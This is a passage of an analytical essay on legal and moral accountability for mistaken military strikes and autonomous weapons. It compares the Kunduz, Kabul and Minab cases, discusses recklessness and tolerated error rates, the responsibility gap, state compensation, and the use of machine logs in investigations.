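A mistaken strike can have four kinds of consequence. A court can convict a person of a crime, depending on that person's state of mind. The military can discipline its members for breaking a procedure, even if they meant no harm. A state can be responsible for breaching international law whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. Victims may receive money, either as reparation for a breach or as a voluntary (*ex gratia*) payment made without admitting liability.

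| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | None | None | None announced |
| Military discipline | 16 people, administrative penalties only | Nobody | None announced |
| US position | Apology, but no war crime | Apology, but no violation of the law of war | No acceptance of responsibility |
| Money for victims | $6,000 for each death | Offer of payments and help to leave Afghanistan | No known offer |

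The penalties after Kunduz ranged from counselling and retraining to removal from command. Military investigators said no one was charged because the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the decision not to prosecute inexplicable, because there are precedents for prosecuting reckless or negligent killing, including under American military law. His objection is strong because, even if the attack was not a war crime, US military law punishes involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty, neither of which requires an intention to kill civilians.

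After the Kabul strike, two senior commanders recommended changes to procedure but no punishments, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice. The difference from Kunduz is understandable if discipline is for breaking rules. The gunship crew at Kunduz had coordinates that contradicted the description they relied on. The inspector general thought the Kabul cell had mostly misread ambiguous evidence, although more people had time to think before that strike.

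Officials have described causes of the Minab strike without naming anyone at fault. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the unreleased review also lists staffing cuts among the causes. A disciplinary inquiry is meant to find someone who skipped a step, so it is poorly suited to judging the officials who decided how many people would be available to carry out the steps.

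Hathaway and Khan know of no case in which a member of the US forces was held criminally responsible for a mistaken strike in the counterterrorism campaigns they studied. A civilian court can reach a different result. In 2022 Dutch judges convicted three men in their absence of murdering the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which pro-Russian separatists had shot down over Ukraine. The missile crew probably mistook the airliner for a military transport, but the judges held that whoever fired still meant to bring down the plane and kill the people in it. The separatists lacked the immunity from murder charges that members of a state's armed forces normally have for lawful acts of war.

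### Does a known error rate remove the excuse?

All these cases began with somebody's false belief about a target. With an autonomous weapon, officials would know beforehand roughly how often it attacks the wrong people. That suggests an argument against them:

1. A mistaken attack is excusable only if the mistake was reasonable.
2. Whoever fields a weapon with a known error rate foresees that it will wrongly kill some people.
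3. Foreseeing those deaths and going ahead anyway is recklessness.
4. So a military that publishes a tolerated error rate can no longer plead a reasonable mistake.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person, by contrast, should have noticed the risk but didn't.

The argument starts from the rule on mistake of fact, which concerns what a person believed. Software has no beliefs, so the rule has to be applied to the commander's. A gunner who fires on a bus because he wrongly thinks it is a launcher has made a mistake of fact. A commander who activates the weapon expects about one in 1,000 of its attacks to hit the wrong target, and that estimate may be correct. If it is, he can't use mistake of fact as an excuse and has to justify taking the risk.

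How confidently a person can foresee a wrongful attack depends on how many attacks they are responsible for. If a weapon makes one error in 1,000 attacks, a lieutenant who launches ten has a 1 percent chance of at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.999¹⁰). With 100 attacks, the chance is almost 10 percent. With 13,000, as in the first weeks of the Iran war, it is practically 100 percent. The officials who approve a weapon for a whole war will never see a target, but they can be surer than anyone who launches it that it will kill the wrong people.

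Some errors are predictable with ordinary weapons too. An air force that drops thousands of guided bombs knows that a few will malfunction and land on houses, and nobody calls it reckless merely for using bombs. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations with a death rate of one in 1,000 expects ten deaths. People may judge the risk justified in both cases. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and the argument leaves out that condition. To prove it, a prosecutor would need more than the error rate, such as evidence that a trained crew would have made fewer mistakes on the same mission, or that the military knew of a cheap fix and didn't install it.

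Law professor Jens Ohlin also worries, in discussing Kunduz, that if recklessness counts as intent, lawful collateral damage becomes a crime too, because the attacker knows civilians will die. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* explains the rule he wants to protect, that an otherwise lawful attack can stay lawful even if civilian deaths are certain. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate question from reckless intent. Their argument is stronger, since a court can ask whether a risk was excessive without condemning every known risk. Ohlin would solve the problem with a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

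Collateral damage, however, is only a partial precedent for tolerating mistakes. The law allows a commander to accept the baker's death if destroying the rockets is worth it. If a weapon destroys a water tanker by mistake, that attack achieves nothing to weigh against the deaths, so the weapon's defenders have to point to the advantage of all the other attacks. *Mistakes in War* criticizes the law of war for mostly judging attacks one at a time, which leaves a court no established way to weigh the deaths in one attack against the advantage gained in others.

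A commander could also answer that he knew the error rate but not that this strike would go wrong. If he had known which attack in 1,000 would fail, he would have cancelled it. This is a good defence to a charge of knowingly attacking civilians, but a weaker one to a charge of recklessness, because a man who throws bricks from a motorway bridge is reckless even if he doesn't know which car he will hit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that negligence in civil law depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. It concludes that people who deploy AI agents can't rely on the agents' unpredictability as a defence. Criminal courts require more than negligence, but the same reasoning about foresight applies.

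An error rate can also be specific to one kind of object, such as the make of water tanker that the drones in the previous section mistook for a launcher. A commander who knows of that fault and still sends the drones into a town with such tankers is running a much higher risk than one in 1,000. Most people would call that reckless, even if the weapon's average error rate over the whole war stayed within the budget.

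Even a proven case of recklessness might not be a war crime, because the authorities disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The table follows the account in *Mistakes in War*.

| Authority | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentaries | Yes, for wilful killing and for attacks on civilians, but negligence is not |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | Yes, for attacks on civilians, though not for every crime |
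| Special Court for Sierra Leone | For ordering or aiding crimes, awareness of a "substantial likelihood" is enough |
| International Criminal Court | Generally no, and even an unreasonable mistake can excuse if it is honest |
| US Law of War Manual | Does not address intent directly, but prohibits "wanton disregard" for civilian casualties |

Some scholars treat the International Criminal Court's rule as the general one, but Hathaway and Khan think it is strict because the court is a last resort for the gravest crimes. In their view, national courts remain free to punish recklessness. The court's own treaty supports them well, since it disclaims any effect on other international law. Even under the less strict rules of other tribunals, it would be difficult to prosecute a commander whose weapon kept to its budget. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, a person who ordered an attack had to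 be aware of a substantial likelihood of a crime to be guilty, and a chance of one in 1,000 is hard to call substantial.

Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, a person intends a consequence if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". When officials approve 13,000 attacks, some wrongful deaths meet that description. But the crime of attacking civilians also requires that the attacker meant civilians to be the object of the attack, and these officials want the weapon to hit launchers.

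So the argument doesn't succeed as it stands. Publishing a tolerance changes a commander's defence from "I thought it was a launcher" to "the risk was justified, and we had done what we could to reduce it". If investigators find four wrongful attacks per 1,000 and the commander keeps using the weapon, a prosecutor can also use the published ceiling of one per 1,000 as evidence that he knew the risk was too high.

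This discourages militaries from measuring their error rates, because a military that never does so can plead ignorance, while publishing the rate supplies evidence against it. Hathaway, who wrote the paper's proposals for reform without Khan, argues that failing to take reasonable measures to identify and learn from repeated mistakes is itself reckless. If courts accepted that, a state would face less legal risk by publishing its error rate than by not doing so.

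The reported events before Minab look more like recklessness than setting an error budget does. If commanders did bypass the alerts about old intelligence, as The New Arab relays, they knew of a risk and could have had someone check the building. Their best defence would be that such alerts were too common to mean much. A court would need to know the content and number of the alerts and who dismissed them.

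### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using weapons that choose their own targets is wrong because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the civilians they kill. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can bear that responsibility. The designers can't control what the weapon learns, and they may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander ordered its use but didn't choose the target, so blaming him for the choice is unfair. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear the full blame.

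A Future of Life Institute article on the views of the philosopher Peter Asaro compares a weapon's "decision" to kill civilians to a computer freezing and losing someone's work. The person is annoyed but doesn't think the computer meant to do it.

Human Rights Watch (2015) makes a legal version of the argument. A superior can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But a weapon can't commit a crime because it has no guilty mind, as the legal website Rethinking SLIC also explains, so the superior has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

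That rules out only one way of holding a commander responsible. He is also responsible for his own acts, which with an autonomous weapon include choosing the area, the hours and the class of target. Militaries already expect officers to answer for things they didn't control in detail. A navy, for example, can remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep. Ramos writes that after his platoon fired on the wrong location, he immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility, although other soldiers had supplied the information and fired the shots.

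Holding an officer responsible for a strike's results, even when he was not at fault, suits military discipline better than criminal law. Bad results can justify removing him from command, but sending him to prison should require some fault of his own. Holding him responsible is also fair only if he knew what he was using. If the testers concealed that the weapon confuses tankers with launchers, most of the blame moves to them.

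Developers know a weapon's faults better than commanders do, but they are hard to sue in the United States. Human Rights Watch attributes this to the immunity of military manufacturers and to loopholes in product liability law. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which had a highly automated air-defence system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

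Strict liability, which requires no fault, would avoid arguments about what the developers knew. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, that can cause serious harm even when everyone is careful. Rethinking SLIC considers extending it to the programmer, manufacturer or user of an autonomous weapon, but notes that courts confine it to narrow circumstances. It would also do little against companies that remain immune from suit.

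Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial moral question is whether the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible for the deaths it causes. Governments, they say, have a duty to regulate its design and manufacture accordingly. If everyone has met a properly chosen standard, a death may be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a storm that no engineer could have expected.

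This is a good reply to the claim that every wrongful death needs a culprit, but it depends heavily on who chose the standard. People who drive over a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for the government that regulates it. People living where an autonomous weapon is used are mostly foreigners who never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. Much of the benefit goes to the attacking state's soldiers, who no longer have to fly the mission.

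Sparrow's gap is also less specific to machines than it first seems. After the Kabul strike, inspectors could identify everyone in the strike cell, but the Pentagon punished none of them. Sparrow could reply that those people, unlike a machine, were at least capable of guilt. But that difference may matter little to a victim's family if nobody is blamed in either case.

In 2019 the states in the UN weapons talks adopted guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Neither these principles nor the US directive on autonomous weapons specifies whether the commander, the developer or the approving official answers for a death within the tolerated error rate.

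### Making the state pay

States are the easiest party to identify, because every autonomous weapon a military uses belongs to some state's forces. Under existing law, a state that breaches the law of war must make full reparation, which means paying compensation, restoring what it destroyed where possible, and acknowledging the wrong. The state owes this whether or not any soldier is found guilty. Hathaway and Khan also emphasise the duty under the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law. Hathaway argues that a state can breach this duty by leaving in place a system that keeps producing avoidable mistakes, even if no single strike was reckless. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, similarly argues that the law demands learning from Minab and preventing the next failure.

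Reasonable mistakes are the weak point in holding a state responsible. If such a mistake breaches no rule, the state owes nothing, and wrongful deaths within a carefully tested error budget could fall into this category.

To close that gap, the law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed holding states responsible for serious violations that autonomous weapons commit without any human acting intentionally or recklessly (*War Torts*, 2016). She expects such violations to happen and thinks nobody should face criminal liability for them. She compares the situation with the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines fostered the development of modern tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to all weapons and to lawful harm. States would pay whenever their acts in war harm civilians, which would compensate victims and give militaries a financial reason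 to be careful. The baker's family would receive money, as would the families of the suppliers who died because analysts mistook them for fighters.

Whether the financial reason works depends on the amount paid. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians who died on the airliner, or about $250,000 per death. It paid $6,000 per death at Kunduz. The 13 wrongful attacks imagined in the previous section would kill 193 people, 157 of them at Minab.

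| Payment per death | Cost of 193 deaths | Saving from a check that prevents half of them |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| $250,000 | $48 million | $24 million |

If the check cost $10 million, it would pay for itself only at the higher rate. At the lower rate, payments for all 193 deaths would total less than the price of one Tomahawk missile, roughly $2 million. Militaries have other reasons to avoid killing civilians, but payments as small as those at Kunduz add little financial incentive.

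A rich state might come to see the payments as a fee for careless attacks. Human Rights Watch similarly doubts that no-fault compensation is enough, because it gives victims money without assigning blame. Crootof answers that the two systems should exist side by side, as tort and criminal law do. A driver's insurer pays the injured pedestrian, and the police can still charge the driver. The more serious obstacle is political, because powerful states would have to agree to pay for harm that the law now lets them cause without paying, and someone other than the paying state would have to decide who was a civilian.

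### What machine logs could show

All these forms of accountability depend on finding out what happened. After Kabul, the inspector general had to ask the people involved what they had seen and thought under extreme pressure. An autonomous weapon could keep a running record that includes the software version, the images, the score for each object, the thresholds, the no-strike list it carried and the name of the person who activated it.

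Suppose that two minutes before launch, the weapon in the Kabul example had been 30 percent confident that a shape in the courtyard was a child, and its threshold for calling off an attack was 50 percent. The log would show that it had detected the child and fired anyway, so investigators would ask who set the threshold and what trials supported it. If the score had been 1 percent, they would instead look at how the developers trained the detector.

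Investigators could also rerun the software on an altered copy of the video. If they removed the water jugs and the software no longer scored the car as a bomb, they would know how much the jugs had contributed. They can't run this test on human analysts, who may not know why they became suspicious and can't forget what they have since learned about the strike.

Logs from ordinary planning software could settle how far reliance on AI contributed to the strike at Minab. The New York Times reported in March that Claude, Anthropic's language model, doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A complete log would show whether any program put the school forward, who approved it, how long that person had the file open and who dismissed the alert about old intelligence. It would also weaken President Trump's view,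 quoted by Cohen, that "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

But a log records what the software computed, which may be wrong. The imagined weapon at Minab would have logged its strike as a correct attack on a naval facility. Someone would still have to visit the site or talk to survivors to find out what it hit. A weapon that explodes on impact also destroys its records unless it has transmitted them first, which jamming may prevent. A log of a reviewer's four-second approval can't show whether she was careless or had studied the same building the day before.

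Good records are of little use if the people responsible for a strike control them. In March 2019, US forces bombed a crowd near Baghuz in Syria, and an analyst wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The ground unit that ordered the strike also assessed the civilian deaths. The public learned of the message only in November 2021, from The New York Times.

Other records go missing or are never reviewed. When Khan sued for the military's casualty files, she found that in an index of 130 records, those of 68 incidents were incomplete or missing. In one case, a report of deaths at a funeral in Iraq came with video showing the entrance of a house. The officer assessing the report searched the strike logs only around the nearest cemetery, found nothing and closed the case. The military then announced that it had reviewed "available information and strike video",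 although the assessment included no video review.

Hathaway proposes an independent unit to investigate civilian casualties, at least half an hour of video after each strike, and discipline for commanders who fail to keep adequate records. Independence would matter even more for machine logs, because only a few specialists can interpret them and most would work for the military or the manufacturer. These specialists might also have reason to be cautious, since Cohen reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's director lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. CNN's sources say that the Pentagon now restricts even basic planning details that the services used to share.

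Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who obtained the scores and thresholds could learn how to fool the weapon. An inspector or judge with security clearance could examine those in private. The military could publish how many attacks the weapon made, how many of those attacks were checked on the ground by investigators, how many of the checked attacks hit the wrong target, and whether anyone overrode a warning. An enemy could do little with this information, but without it nobody outside the military could tell whether the weapon had stayed within its error budget.
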